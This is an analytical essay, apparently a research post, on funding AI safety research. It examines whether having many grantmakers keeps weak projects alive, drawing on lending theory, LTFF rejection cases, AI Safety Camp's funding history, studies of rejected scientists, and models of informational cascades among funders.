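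Let a be the probability that a slow project succeeds, R its payoff if it does, and c(a) the cost of the supervision needed to reach that probability. A lender acting alone supervises until the marginal cost, c′(a), equals R. If an outsider must receive 1/a after a success, the first lender keeps only R − 1/a, so it stops where c′(a) = R − 1/a. It supervises less, so the finished project is worth less.

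The project that returns 1.5 can illustrate this. Suppose success pays 4 and supervision costs (8/3)a², where a is the chance of success. A lender acting alone would choose a 75% chance, which gives an expected payment of 3, or 1.5 after the supervision cost of 1.5. Now suppose an outsider expects that 75% chance and asks for 1.33 out of the 4. The first lender keeps only 2.67 and would supervise just enough for a 50% chance. An outsider who realises this must ask for 2, which lowers the chance to 37.5%. It must then ask for 2.67, which lowers the chance to 25%, and then for the entire 4. That would leave the first lender no reason to supervise, so the outsider refuses and the project stops. Applicants with slow projects can foresee this, so they don't apply.

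Dewatripont and Maskin find that the two arrangements select different projects only when finishing a slow project is worth more than 1 under a rich lender's supervision and less than 1 under a poor lender's. The poor lender then funds only quick projects, while the rich lender funds both kinds and completes the slow ones. A lender who cared about everyone's welfare instead of its own profit would be even more willing to finish slow projects, because it would also count the applicant's benefit. If completing a project were worth 0.8 to the lender and 0.3 to the applicant, a profit-seeking lender would stop, but a benevolent one would continue because the total, 1.1, is more than 1.

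The poor lender does better only because it discourages bad applications. If an applicant prefers half a project to none, she will apply to either lender. The poor lender then loses 1 on each slow project, while the rich lender loses only 0.5 by finishing it. Ending a failing project early can therefore lose more than finishing it, even when the project should never have started.

Later work applies the same reasoning to research. Huang and Xu (1998), in *Financing Mechanisms and R&D Investment*, argue that differences in information and conflicts of interest among joint investors help them stop bad projects, which a single investor can't commit to doing. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm*, extend this to investors who could each afford the whole project. Their argument is strongest for very uncertain research, where nobody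 can pick the good projects in advance and stopping the bad ones matters most. They find that pharmaceutical companies with more research alliances invent more new drugs. That fits the theory, but companies with better scientists might both invent more drugs and attract more partners, and the finding does not show that alliances stop bad projects sooner.

### What small lenders do to slow but good work

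Refusing to pay twice does serious harm if some of the best projects are slow. Dewatripont and Maskin add a third kind of project, which needs two units but eventually returns far more than it costs. After the first unit, nobody can tell it from a bad slow project. If small lenders assume that every unfinished project is bad, capable applicants choose quick, modest projects. Only people with bad projects would then ask for a second payment, so the lenders' assumption is correct. If large lenders expect capable people to propose ambitious projects, that expectation can also be correct, and everyone is at least as well off as in the first case.

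Suppose one applicant in five is capable, a quick project returns 1.2, and bad slow projects are like the one in the supervision example. The large lenders' approach is then better if an ambitious project returns more than 5.4 for the two units it costs. If four in five are capable, an ambitious project needs to return only about 2.6. AI safety research often takes several years to show results, so a series of short grants from funders who each expect results could push researchers towards work that produces papers quickly.

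### How grants differ from loans

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, rescuing a project is hard mainly because the new lender wants a share of the proceeds, which gives the first lender less reason to supervise the work. Grantmakers don't want repayment, so if both funders care about the research itself, the first has as much reason to supervise it as before. That mostly removes the obstacle, although the new funder may still know less than the first about how the work has gone.

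That lack of knowledge can help a weak project. In the model, only slow projects need a second loan, so asking for one reveals that something has gone wrong. But nearly all continuing research needs a second grant. A new funder who has not seen the project's record may find it hard to tell whether the work is going well, and may judge a failing agenda as though it were a new idea.

Success is also harder to recognise than in lending. An unpaid loan has plainly failed, but experts can dispute the value of an alignment agenda's papers for years. The first funder may not know that a project is failing, so it may not decide to stop, even if it has little money. It may also find reasons to believe that one more year will be enough.

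Dewatripont and Maskin explain that by a lender's size they mean how much money it still has available, not how large it is overall. A funder that makes small grants can therefore still count as large. BlueDot's rapid grants are small, for example, but it could easily pay most of those grantees again. A regrantor who has spent a fixed budget is closer to their small lender, but the grantee can still go to another regrantor who has money left.

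The threat of losing a grant halfway may not discourage many weak applicants. Someone who receives a year's salary to try AI safety research has gained income, experience and contacts even if nobody renews the grant. A funder that refuses to renew it saves the cost of the second year, but the threat of refusal probably did not stop the person from applying for the first. The threat is more serious for someone who leaves a secure job or hires staff.

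Two fundraising rules can bring grants closer to the lending model. One is a minimum fundraising goal, under which nobody pays unless pledges reach a set total. If that total requires three of the ten funders in the running example, a weak project passes a renewal only 1.2% of the time and almost never passes three in a row. A strong project passes three in a row 58% of the time, compared with 98% when one funder is enough. As with first grants, the protection is weaker if funders think alike or one donor can fill the gap alone. A low goal offers little protection, because a project can meet it with one enthusiastic donor and continue at a smaller scale.

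With a matching pledge, a funder promises a dollar for each dollar that others give, up to a limit. This lets a rich funder act like a poor one, since it pays only if somebody else also thinks the project is worth the money. But matching also makes rescue cheaper for the next donor, who can buy $40,000 of work for $20,000. And if nobody else gives, the first funder may still pay the whole amount to save half-finished work, just as Dewatripont and Maskin's lender breaks its promise. The pledge works only if donors stick to it when a project they like falls short.

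### Ending a grant and ending a project

A funder can stop its payments, but the project ends only if nobody else replaces the money and the people involved can't continue without it. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, withholding the second unit of funding ends the project because no one else will provide it. A small AI safety project may be able to get money elsewhere. If a weak project in the running example has ten possible funders and its current one refuses, it still has a 37% chance of finding money among the other nine, only slightly less than the 40% it had before.

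The second argument is right that a funder may be far more lenient towards a project it has already paid for than towards a new one. Suppose the current funder renews a weak project half the time, because it knows the people and wants to see the work finished, while the other funders still accept it 5% of the time.

| Who can pay for the renewal | Passes one renewal | Passes three in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
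| One strict funder (5%) | 5% | 0.01% |
| One lenient funder (50%) | 50% | 12.5% |
| Ten strict funders, any one enough | 40% | 6% |
| One lenient and nine strict funders, any one enough | 68% | 32% |
| Ten strict funders, three needed | 1.2% | almost never |

Replacing one lenient funder with ten strict ones ends weak projects somewhat sooner. Adding nine strict funders while keeping the lenient one makes weak projects last longer, because a project can then survive if its old funder stays loyal or if a new one funds it by mistake. Many funders therefore help end failing projects only if their presence makes the current funder stricter, or if a project needs several of them to agree.

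For an individual researcher who needs $40,000, neither is likely, because many funders can pay the whole amount. The first argument fits this case better, and a funder that wants to end such a project can usually only stop contributing.

The second argument applies better to a project whose next stage costs more than any one willing funder has left. Such a project needs several funders at once, and any of them may be able to end it by leaving. The argument applies especially well if the project's results are clear and its staff would lose a lot by starting work that stops halfway.

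When an organisation has a grant as large as Redwood Research's, much of its work would probably end if the funder stopped paying. But a funder that rich can also afford to renew the grant, so the organisation's survival depends mainly on how willing the funder is to stop.

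## What is known about rejected projects that found money elsewhere?

The worked examples so far assume that everyone knows which projects are weak, but in real cases people disagree. Nobody has followed a large group of rejected AI safety projects to see how many found money later and what they did with it. The most direct evidence comes from a grantmaker who rejected some of these projects.

### Cases from the Long-Term Future Fund

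In August 2023 Linchuan Zhang, who evaluated grants for the LTFF, published nine anonymised examples of projects, mostly from his own work there. He wrote that other grantmakers or private donors had later funded many of them.

In two examples, the fund refused a researcher a second grant after seeing what the first had produced. One researcher had produced no results, not even negative ones, and had not explained why. The other had produced results that Zhang and his colleagues thought mediocre, so they decided the money would do more good elsewhere. Zhang thought this might be the most common reason on the list. If another funder then paid for either researcher's work, it may well have been supporting a failing agenda, though outsiders have only the fund's judgment of the work's quality.

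Three more rejections depended on specialist knowledge. One academic proposed research that the application called new, in a field that nobody at the fund knew. Zhang asked a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said it was a common line of inquiry there. Someone Zhang consulted about a second academic said that their published work lacked rigour by the standards of their own field. The third application had endorsements and many fashionable terms, but the evaluators could not tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. A funder that skipped these enquiries could easily have taken all three applications at face value.

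In two cases the problem was the applicant. In one, another grantmaker warned the fund about a project leader's competence in a sensitive field. In the other, Zhang looked into rumours and found enough evidence of misconduct to advise against a grant.

Several donors said they had funded a project because they were confident that the LTFF would approve it and that they could fund it faster. The LTFF had already rejected some of these projects, and one of its managers doubted that others would have met its bar. When donors reason this way, a weak project gets another chance at funding without another evaluation.

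By contrast, Zhang gives the last example as a case of too much caution. He noticed some minor warning signs in an applicant's history and started to investigate, but another grantmaker had already funded the project, apparently without the same checks. When he followed up later, he was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. This is the only one of the nine examples whose outcome he reports.

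Zhang's nine examples can't show how often rejected projects find money or deserve it. He chose them partly because they involved a risk of harm or were interesting, and he changed details and merged some cases to protect the applicants. He says most projects are rejected simply because the expected results don't justify the cost. The examples are also a tiny share of all rejections. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, report that the LTFF made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and accepted 37% of applications, which implies more than 500 rejections.

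Some of those refusals had more to do with when the project applied than with its quality. The LTFF raised its funding bar at the end of 2022, when less money was available. By its own ratings, 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar. In mid-2023 it also put on hold about 40% of the grants that did meet the new bar. A project from this group that found money elsewhere would count as rejected, even though the LTFF had recently funded similar ones.

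### How AI Safety Camp kept going

AI Safety Camp has a much fuller public record, because its organisers have openly asked for money and answered their critics. The camp is a part-time online programme in which newcomers to the field work in small teams for about three months. Each team has a research lead, who proposes the project and helps carry it out. The organisers have run eleven camps, the first in 2018.

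At first the money came from established funders. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) records a grant of $85,000 to the camp. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, the camp had received $180,000 from EA Funds, $130,000 from SFF and $290,000 from the Future Fund, which got its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the organisers set aside $255,000 in case its creditors demanded the money back. In June 2023 they froze a year's salary for three staff. One left, and the other two ran the ninth camp as volunteers.

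The LTFF had meanwhile stopped funding the camp. Oliver Habryka, then an LTFF fund manager, gave his reasons in a comment on the organisers' later appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. He had evaluated what he thought was the 2023 programme, mostly by looking at the research leads and their teams. Almost none of them excited him, and he thought the leads were noticeably weaker than in past years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few, so he recommended against a grant. He still thought well of the LTFF's grants to earlier camps. Although the grant would have been a renewal, the decision depended on a forecast about new teams, much as it would for a first grant.

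Two other large funders, the SFF and Open Philanthropy, also turned the camp down, but these were not three independent opinions because, according to the organisers, the same person evaluated the camp for both the LTFF and SFF. In early 2023, Open Philanthropy rejected a short application for money to replace the FTX funding, and a manager there later confirmed that it had evaluated the camp and decided not to fund it.

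Ellen and Linsefors (2024), two of the organisers, published their appeal on 24 January. They had no savings left to run another camp unpaid. One private donor had given €5,000, and five people had pledged $7,000 on Manifund. Unless they found another $21,000, Manifund would return the pledges. The $28,000 target would pay only for a minimal version, in which the organisers would help research leads get started and then leave them to work on their own. An ordinary camp with three staff and stipends for everyone would have cost about $313,000.

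Manifund extended the deadline by two weeks, and the appeal passed its target. A few months later, Ellen reported that the organisers had found enough money for back pay and for salaries at the tenth camp. For that camp, AI Safety Camp's next fundraising page lists $65,500 through Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from SFF's Speculators, while SFF's main round gave nothing.

| Period | Source | Amount | Notes |
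| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To July 2022 | Future Fund | $290,000 | Organisers later set aside $255,000 of FTX money |
| To July 2022 | EA Funds | $180,000 | LTFF gave $85,000 in 2021 |
| To July 2022 | SFF | $130,000 | |
| For the 2023 camp | LTFF | $0 | Evaluator recommended against a grant |
| For the tenth camp | Manifund donors | $65,500 | Target was $28,000 |
| For the tenth camp | Other private donors | $7,500 | |
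| For the tenth camp | SFF Speculators | $30,000 | No grant from the main round |
| 2025 | SFF main round | $200,000 | $110,000 of it depended on matching donations |

The organisers were soon short of money again. *Funding Case* (Ellen, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024) asked for at least $15,000 to support ten projects without a full camp, $40,000 for a camp with 25 projects, or $300,000 for one with 40 projects and stipends. In late January 2025, with about ten days left, the organisers had raised only $6,000. Ellen (2025) titled a second appeal *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"*. The eleventh camp went ahead.

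Later that year the camp received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, its largest award in the table apart from the FTX money. The fund had divided that round's evaluators into a main track of six, a fairness track of three and a freedom track of three. All of the $200,000 came from the freedom track. The other two tracks recommended nothing, and averaging all twelve evaluators' priorities also gave the camp zero. The money may have run out before reaching the camp, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that an evaluator disliked it. But if the main track had been the only one, the camp would have received nothing from the round beyond its Speculation Grant.

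Two of the three evaluators in the freedom track, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, had already praised the camp publicly. Watson wrote on its Manifund page that the camp had supported her own projects over several years. The third evaluator is anonymous, and SFF doesn't say which evaluators favoured the grant.

One group of evaluators fairly often supported a project alone. Of the 88 recommendations SFF lists for 2025, 30 came entirely from one track, with nothing from the other two or from the average. This is some of the best public evidence of how often evaluators in this field disagree, though it leaves out every project that none of the three tracks supported. The tracks also had different aims, and evaluators could discuss applications with one another.

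SFF promised $110,000 of the $200,000 as a one-for-one matching pledge. Applicants who agreed to take money this way got a boost in SFF's calculations. On 24 January 2026, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen's appeal on Manifund, sought $90,000, with a minimum of $20,000, and had no pledges there. At that point $90,000 of SFF's match remained, and the offer was due to end on 31 March. A later version of the appeal put the remaining match at $50,000, so donors had by then unlocked a little over half of the $110,000.

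### The dispute over the camp's value

These donors either rescued a good project that its main funders had misjudged or kept a weak one going for several years. Supporters of AI Safety Camp rely mostly on what former participants have done since. By late 2024 the camp listed 43 jobs in AI safety that alumni had taken and ten organisations they had founded. Its first nine camps had about 380 participants, or roughly nine for every known job. Not everyone would count the same jobs as successes, and the organisers themselves consider positions at OpenAI harmful.

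The organisers also list $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began at the camp. More than four-fifths of this went to three of the eleven projects. SFF gave about half of the total and the LTFF about $179,000, so funders that turned down the camp also paid for work that came out of it. The largest amount, $594,000, went to a project on policy proposals for high-risk AI that started at the 2023 camp, and $200,000 of that came from Open Philanthropy. Habryka seems to have been judging that year's teams, but this may have been one of the few he liked. The grants reflect other funders' opinions of the projects and don't measure what the projects achieved.

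Several alumni say the camp changed their careers. Lucius Bushnaq, who gave the €5,000, began a project at the sixth camp that continued for two years, first with LTFF grants and then at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems. He thinks that without the camp he would probably have entered the field at least a year later, and might never have done so. JJ Hepburn, who later worked at AI Safety Support, estimates that he started full-time work at least 18 months earlier because of it. But people who did well afterwards are more likely to write on a fundraising page than people who left the field. The organisers mention one participant who regretted joining because they would have learned more from other activities.

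The camp hired Arb Research, a consultancy, to measure its effects more carefully. In their appeal, Ellen and Linsefors cited Arb's preliminary estimate that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. At that rate, the $103,000 listed for the tenth camp would produce three to nine researchers. Critics replied that a firm is unlikely to judge a client harshly. The camp also counts Arb among the organisations that grew out of it, and one of Arb's founders had taken part in early camps. The organisers say that they asked for an honest assessment and that Arb gave the job to an evaluator with no connection to the camp.

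A second objection, from a commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, was that counting researchers is a poor measure because a few people produce most of the valuable research. He argued that an evaluation should instead measure what recent alumni went on to produce. He found only two papers from 2022 or later in the camp's list, neither at a leading conference, although the latest camp he counted had 52 participants. He also suggested that newer and more selective programmes, such as MATS, now attracted the strongest people.

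The organisers replied that they were looking for people whom selective programmes miss, and that some participants went on to MATS. They said they did not push teams to publish because most of the value came from learning by doing. Another supporter noted that the whole list had only eight papers, so the rate had hardly fallen since the early camps, which even critics respected. A participant who thought MATS had helped him more still favoured funding the camp, which he guessed was about 50 times cheaper.

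Much of the disagreement is about how selective the camp should be. The camp accepts any project that meets a minimum standard, provided its leader can explain how it might help and it doesn't look dangerous. Linsefors said she wasn't surprised that an evaluator would dislike most of the resulting projects, but she expected evaluators to disagree about which ones were bad. If she is right, a funder who judges the camp by its average project will tend to reject it, while one who hopes for a few successes may support it. Habryka complained that the average quality had fallen, but neither side has published project ratings that would show whether it had.

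Some donors had reservations that had little to do with quality. Austin Chen of Manifund made a small donation because of the camp's record, but hesitated to give more partly because he disliked its projects on stopping or pausing AI development, which made up about five of its roughly thirty projects. He also wondered why other donors weren't more interested, and admitted that he knew little about the camp beyond what he had read.

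Mowshowitz's endorsement also draws on other people's opinions. The camp's fundraising pages quote him as saying that it is by all accounts "the gold standard for this type of thing", and that he would start there if he were funding a programme to bring people into the field. He is an influential evaluator, but his endorsement is not an independent measurement of the camp's results.

### Promising work that some funders turned down

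Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, is a clearer case of a project that did well after rejection. Its founders say that the startup accelerator Y Combinator and an effective altruism programme in the Bahamas both turned it down, but ACX Grants funded it. In February 2022 the LTFF added $200,000 to pay the three founders for four months. Zhang recommended that grant too. According to Bergal and colleagues, he was unsure about it at the time, recommended it mainly because of the team, and had not decided whether play-money markets would do much good.

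He soon felt much better about the grant because Manifold was adding features quickly and people were using it. By June 2023 he was less sure of Manifold's overall value, though still broadly glad it existed. Chen, one of the founders, went on to start Manifund, where AI Safety Camp later raised money.

Manifold shows that a funder can turn down a capable team, but it is weaker evidence about AI safety research, partly because a forecasting website can count its users within months. Y Combinator was also looking for profitable companies, so its rejection did not mean that Manifold would be a poor use of philanthropic money. Because Manifold became widely known, people tell its story more often than those of rejected startups that found another backer and failed.

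In 2023, Habryka approved $220,000 for Alexander Turner, who had already received several LTFF grants. By his own account, Habryka had expected Turner's line of research to be fruitless. He still disagreed with much of Turner's approach, but the work had produced more insight than he expected, and he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years. Turner did not need another funder because the LTFF kept supporting him. If it had funded only research directions that its evaluator believed in, he would have needed one, and the LTFF might never have learned that its first impression was partly wrong.

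Projects that closed after several refusals are harder to find. People who give up have little reason to publish their rejections, and many small projects never had a public name. AI Safety Camp would have been one of these closed projects if its 2024 appeal had failed. One organiser has said that a rejection in 2021 led her to leave AI safety for a year and that she still does not write grant applications. Nobody can tell from accounts like these whether the projects that disappear are worse than the ones that survive.

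### What larger studies of scientists found

Researchers have better data on rejection in science, where public agencies keep the scores of unsuccessful applicants. In *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared junior scientists who applied for the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005. The scores of 623 applicants fell just short of the funding line, and those of 561 just passed it. The two groups had similar records beforehand, so the main difference between them was the grant.

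Narrowly missing NIH funding once raised an applicant's chance of permanently leaving the NIH system by more than ten percentage points. Those who stayed published about as many papers over the next ten years as those who narrowly won funding. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners.

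One possible reason is that the weaker scientists in the near-miss group had left. To test this, the researchers removed enough low performers from the winning group to offset the near-miss group's extra departures. The near-miss group was still ahead, which suggests that the setback itself may have helped some people, perhaps by making them work harder or choose better questions.

For AI safety, this suggests that a refusal close to the funding bar is weak evidence about how good someone's later work will be. A second funder that supports people who narrowly missed the bar is probably not choosing from a much worse group. The study provides no evidence about applicants who scored far below the line, and most weak projects may come from them. It also followed scientists over several years, during which many would have started different projects, so it can't show that the proposals the NIH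 refused were good.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, found that narrowly missing a grant had a more lasting financial cost in the Netherlands. They used review scores and funding decisions from a €2 billion public grant programme to compare recent PhDs who fell just above and just below the funding line. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. The researchers found no sign that winners did better because of what they had achieved with the first grant.

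Part of the gap arose because rejected applicants applied for further grants less often, and having more funders doesn't help people who have stopped applying. In the running example, 18.4 of the 20 strong applicants find money if they are willing to try five funders. If half of those refused by the first funder gave up, only 13.2 would. A shorter form or a quick invitation to try elsewhere might get more good projects funded than adding another fund would.

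The Dutch result may not fully apply to small AI safety projects. An academic who is turned down for a major national grant may have few alternatives and may also lose the chance of a permanent job. A $5,000 grant matters less to an applicant's reputation, and a small AI safety project can reapply within weeks, though someone without a salary may not be able to wait that long.

*Flows of Research Manuscripts Among Scientific Journals Reveal Hidden Submission Patterns* (Calcagno et al., 2012) examines what happens when rejected work goes elsewhere. The study asked researchers who had published papers in 923 biology journals between 2006 and 2008 whether they had first submitted the work to another journal. About three-quarters had not. Papers first submitted to another journal later received more citations, on average, than papers that went straight to the journal that published them.

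The rejected papers in the survey were not cited less than the others, which suggests they were not simply the weak ones. Referees may have helped authors improve them, or authors may have sent their best work to ambitious journals first. Either explanation makes a past rejection less damning, but the survey included only papers that were eventually published. It doesn't show how many papers were rejected everywhere, or whether they deserved to be.

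Rejected grant applicants also often don't get the detailed comments that journals usually give rejected authors. When SFF's main round gave AI Safety Camp nothing, the organisers received one enthusiastic comment and a general explanation that about 100 projects had swamped the round, neither of which would have told them what to change. Without better feedback, applicants are more likely to reapply with the same project and a new cover letter than to improve the project first, as an author might improve a rejected paper.

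### The data that are missing

To measure the effect of reapplying in AI safety, researchers would need to link applications across funders and know each application's project, date, amount requested, evaluators' scores, decision and main reason for the decision. They could then see how many funders a typical project approaches, how often funders agree, and what share of grantees had been refused elsewhere. Recognizing the same project across applications would take some care, because an applicant may change the title, the budget or the research question between attempts.

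Researchers would also need to know what happened to the projects afterward, including those that nobody funded. Evaluators who did not know a project's funding history could rate its results two or three years later. If projects funded on a second or third attempt did about as well as those funded at once, extra funders would be correcting mistaken rejections. If they did much worse, the extra funders would mostly be prolonging weak work. Failed projects leave few traces, so the researchers would have to contact rejected applicants directly instead of searching for published results.

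If 30% of projects succeed when the first funder accepts them and 20% succeed when a later one does, a study would need about 290 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The LTFF alone made 327 grants in 16 months, so several funders together could probably supply enough cases, but one small fund could not.

Some of the records already exist. The LTFF's managers gave applications numerical scores, so someone with access could compare projects just above and below its funding bar, as the NIH and Dutch studies did. The projects that grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed but its first round did not fund are near misses of a kind, and a short survey a year later could show whether they found another funder, shrank, changed or stopped. Manifund's public proposals would allow a similar check on projects that failed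 to reach their minimum funding, although a researcher would still have to ask the applicants about refusals elsewhere.

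## What should a funder infer from an earlier rejection?

Without such records, a funder has to work out what another funder's refusal means. Projects still looking for money tend to be worse than average, because other funders have already refused some of them. Economists call this adverse selection. Linchuan Zhang, posting as Linch, discussed it alongside his nine examples in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023). Longtermist grantmakers try to improve the long-run future, and AI safety is one of their main causes.

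Linch gave four possible explanations for why a project has no funder. Other grantmakers may never have looked at it, or they may have rejected it for bad reasons, for reasons that don't matter to the new funder, or for good reasons. He thought a new grantmaker would find it hard to tell which applied, and he wasn't sure how to deal with that. Funding everything that looks good would waste money and sometimes do harm. But he also thought it risky to assume that others had already picked the best projects, because grantmakers make mistakes.

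How a funder heard about a project is some evidence of whether others have already rejected it. If the project is well known in the field, Linch thinks there is a decent chance somebody has already evaluated it and said no. A project that the funder found through a private network is less likely to have applied anywhere.

### Why the reason matters

A refusal is evidence against a project only if funders refuse weak projects more often than strong ones. In the running example, a funder refuses 95% of weak projects but also 60% of strong ones, so a refusal is only a mildly bad sign. The table uses invented rates to compare this with other patterns of refusal, and assumes each project has a 20% chance of being strong before the refusal.

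| What the first funder did | Strong projects it refuses | Weak projects it refuses | Chance that a refused project is strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran out of money before reading anything | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Turned half away unread and judged the rest | 80% | 97.5% | 17% |
| Judged every proposal | 60% | 95% | 14% |
| Judged the results of an earlier grant | 10% | 90% | 3% |

One refusal based on poor results lowers the chance that a project is worth funding more than four ordinary refusals would. But if the earlier grant produced public work, the new funder can read that work instead of relying on the refusal.

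Some rejections should even raise a later funder's opinion of a project, because the earlier funder judged it favourably but did not fund it. At grantmaking.ai, reviewers endorsed at least 58 projects that got no grant. In the running example, one funder's favourable view raises the estimated chance that a project is strong from 20% to 67%, whether or not that funder can afford to pay. Someone who knew only that the project got no money might wrongly lower that estimate to 14%.

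A rejection is also weaker evidence against a project when money is short. *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* (Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo, 2012) reports a field experiment on hiring in which employers treated long unemployment as a bad sign, but less so where jobs were scarce and good workers might also struggle to find one. By the same logic, a rejection from the LTFF in mid-2023, when it was putting even good applications on hold, is weaker evidence than one from a fund with money to spare.

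The project may also have changed. In a comment on Linch's post, Niki Kotsenko suggested that an applicant with a bad proposal has probably improved it since the rejection. A few such improvements would be enough to offset the evidence from the rejection. After one refusal in the running example, 12 strong projects and 76 weak ones are still looking for money. If six of those 76 became strong, the group would have a slightly higher share of strong projects than the original 100 applicants. A second funder therefore has good reason to ask what the applicant has changed.

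### How several refusals add up

Several refusals are easiest to combine using odds, which are the chance that a project is strong divided by the chance that it is weak. In the running example, the odds start at 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Each independent refusal multiplies them by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, so after k refusals they are 0.25 × (0.60/0.95)^k. A favourable assessment multiplies them by 0.40/0.05, or 8.

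One refusal lowers the chance that a project is strong from 20% to 14%, and three lower it to 6%. Of the original 100 projects, about 4.3 strong ones and 68.6 weak ones remain after three refusals. A fourth funder accepts 1.7 of the strong ones and 3.4 of the weak ones, so only about 34% of the projects it accepts are strong. A funder that doesn't know about the refusals will expect 67%, which is the share of strong projects among those accepted with no earlier refusals.

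A funder usually sees a mixture of new and previously rejected projects. If half of its applications are new and half have already had three refusals, about 54% of the projects it accepts will be strong. It could lower its expectations for every project without asking about earlier refusals, but it would then be too hard on the new projects and too easy on the rejected ones.

These figures assume that the earlier funders judged independently. The table also includes results for correlated judgements, again with a correlation of one third for both strong and weak projects.

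| Earlier refusals | Chance of being strong (independent) | Next funder's yes is right (independent) | Chance of being strong (correlated) | Next funder's yes is right (correlated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 67% | 20% | 67% |
| 1 | 14% | 56% | 14% | 56% |
| 2 | 9% | 44% | 11% | 49% |
| 3 | 6% | 34% | 9% | 44% |
| 5 | 2% | 17% | 7% | 37% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 3% | 5% | 29% |

When funders' judgements are correlated, three refusals are about as informative as two independent ones. After nine correlated refusals, there is still a 5% chance that the project is strong, whereas nine independent refusals would make that almost impossible. If the same person judged a project for two funders, as happened to AI Safety Camp with the LTFF and SFF, the second refusal adds little or no information.

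### When funders can see each other's decisions

A funder that knows about earlier refusals can avoid some bad grants by asking for stronger evidence. But if every funder does this, a good project that is rejected once can keep being rejected.

Suppose each funder can see what the previous ones decided, and makes a grant only if it thinks the project has at least a 50% chance of being strong. If the first funder likes the project, it puts the chance at 67% and funds it. If the first refuses and the second likes it, the second puts the chance at 56% and also funds it. After two refusals, a third funder who likes the project puts the chance at only 44%, so it refuses.

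The fourth funder can work out that the third would have refused whatever it thought of the project, so it learns nothing from that refusal and refuses too, as does every later funder. Only the first two of the ten funders now act on their own judgment of the project. A strong project's chance of being funded therefore falls from 99% to 64%, and a weak project's from 40% to about 10%.

Two papers published in 1992 explained how this kind of copying can happen among rational people. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts with the belief that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has one private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person with the one hint for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's hint for B cancels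 the first person's hint for A, so she relies on the 51% and also chooses A. The third person therefore learns nothing from her choice, and all 100 people end up at A, although their hints taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named the informational cascade, which begins when someone does best to follow earlier decisions regardless of their own information. One of its examples is a paper submitted to one journal after another, with each referee learning of the earlier rejections. Only rejections can cascade in this case, because one acceptance ends the process. The same is true of a project that needs a single grant. A project that needs several donors could also benefit from a cascade of acceptances, if later donors copied the first.

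In their basic model, people choose in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. If each person's private information is right 75% of the time, a long line of people still settles on the wrong choice about 19% of the time, because later people follow the first few. One person deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time, so hundreds of extra people improve the decision very little.

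It can even be harmful for the first person to be a little better informed than the rest. The second person then copies the first, and nobody after them learns anything more. If the first person were slightly worse informed, the second would use their own judgement and everyone later would benefit. A respected fund that evaluates most projects first could have this effect on smaller funders, even if it is only slightly better at judging them.

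Knowing about refusals isn't necessarily worse than not knowing, however. The next table compares what happens to the 100 applicants under three arrangements.

| What the ten funders know | Strong grantees (of 20) | Weak grantees (of 80) | Strong share of grantees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only their own assessment | 19.9 | 32.1 | 38% |
| Their own assessment and all earlier decisions | 12.8 | 7.8 | 62% |
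| All ten assessments | 16.7 | 0.9 | 95% |

A 50% bar makes sense if funding a weak project loses as much as funding a strong one gains. On that basis, the cascade in the second row is better than the first row, where the many weak grantees outweigh the strong ones. The cascade also needs only 188 evaluations, because after two refusals the other eight funders have no reason to read the application. But it loses those eight opinions, which makes it much worse than the third row, where funders pool their opinions of each project and fund it if at least three of the ten like it.

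The cascade starts later if funders set a lower bar. If funding a strong project gains four times as much as funding a weak one loses, funders should be willing to back a project with a 20% chance of being strong. Five funders would then use their own judgement before the rest began to refuse automatically, and a strong project would have a 92% chance of being funded.

A funder can underestimate a project by counting refusals that carry no information. An eleventh funder who treated ten refusals as independent would put the chance that the project is strong at about 0.25%. If only the first two funders had judged it themselves, the right figure would be 9%. In a comment on Linch's post, Michael Dickens sensibly suggested that funders defer to others more in fields where most funders investigate for themselves than in fields where they mostly defer to one another.

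Cascades are also easy to break because they rest on so little information. In the running example, a third funder who likes the project needs only a little extra evidence to break the cascade, such as a pilot result that is 1.26 times as likely to come from a strong project as from a weak one. The same result would be enough for the tenth funder, however many others had copied the first two refusals. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, in their model, a little public information makes a correct cascade much more likely. When private information is right 75% of the time, the probability of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth person is 81%. It rises to 86% if an average of one equally reliable piece of information becomes public along the way, and to 98% with an average of ten.

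### Do people really follow earlier refusals?

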